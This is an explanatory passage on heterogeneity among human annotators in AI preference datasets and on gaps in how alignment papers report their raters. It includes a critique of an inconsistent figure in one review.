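Pooling people's choices also loses information, because a 70% win for one response doesn't show who the other 30% were or whether they shared a reason. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that annotators in PRISM and another dataset favoured politer responses, while Arena's voters were indifferent to politeness. Chen and colleagues estimated that individuals also differ in the weight they give to length, which averages 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.17. If these weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people prefer the shorter response when all else is equal.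 In Community Alignment, annotators generally favoured bulleted lists, but Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs.

Researchers could make these estimates because the datasets record which annotator made each judgement, but acting on the estimates is harder. Chen and colleagues had a median of six conversations per person. The most useful personal information improved their predictions of which response people would rate higher by only 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of everyone's pooled ratings.

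Published studies often give little information about the people behind the choices. Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 frequently cited papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values. Only 29 of the 94 gave the number of people who rated responses, though some of the others used no human raters. The review also reports that 77% of the papers with human raters omitted the number, but that is inconsistent with the count of 29. If 29 papers were the remaining 23%, about 126 papers would have used human raters, which is more than the whole sample. The reviewers agreed with each other on this item only 63.7% of the time, so the true rate of omission is uncertain. They also found that 91% of the papers did not identify whose values they were using, and they agreed more often on that item, about 80% of the time.
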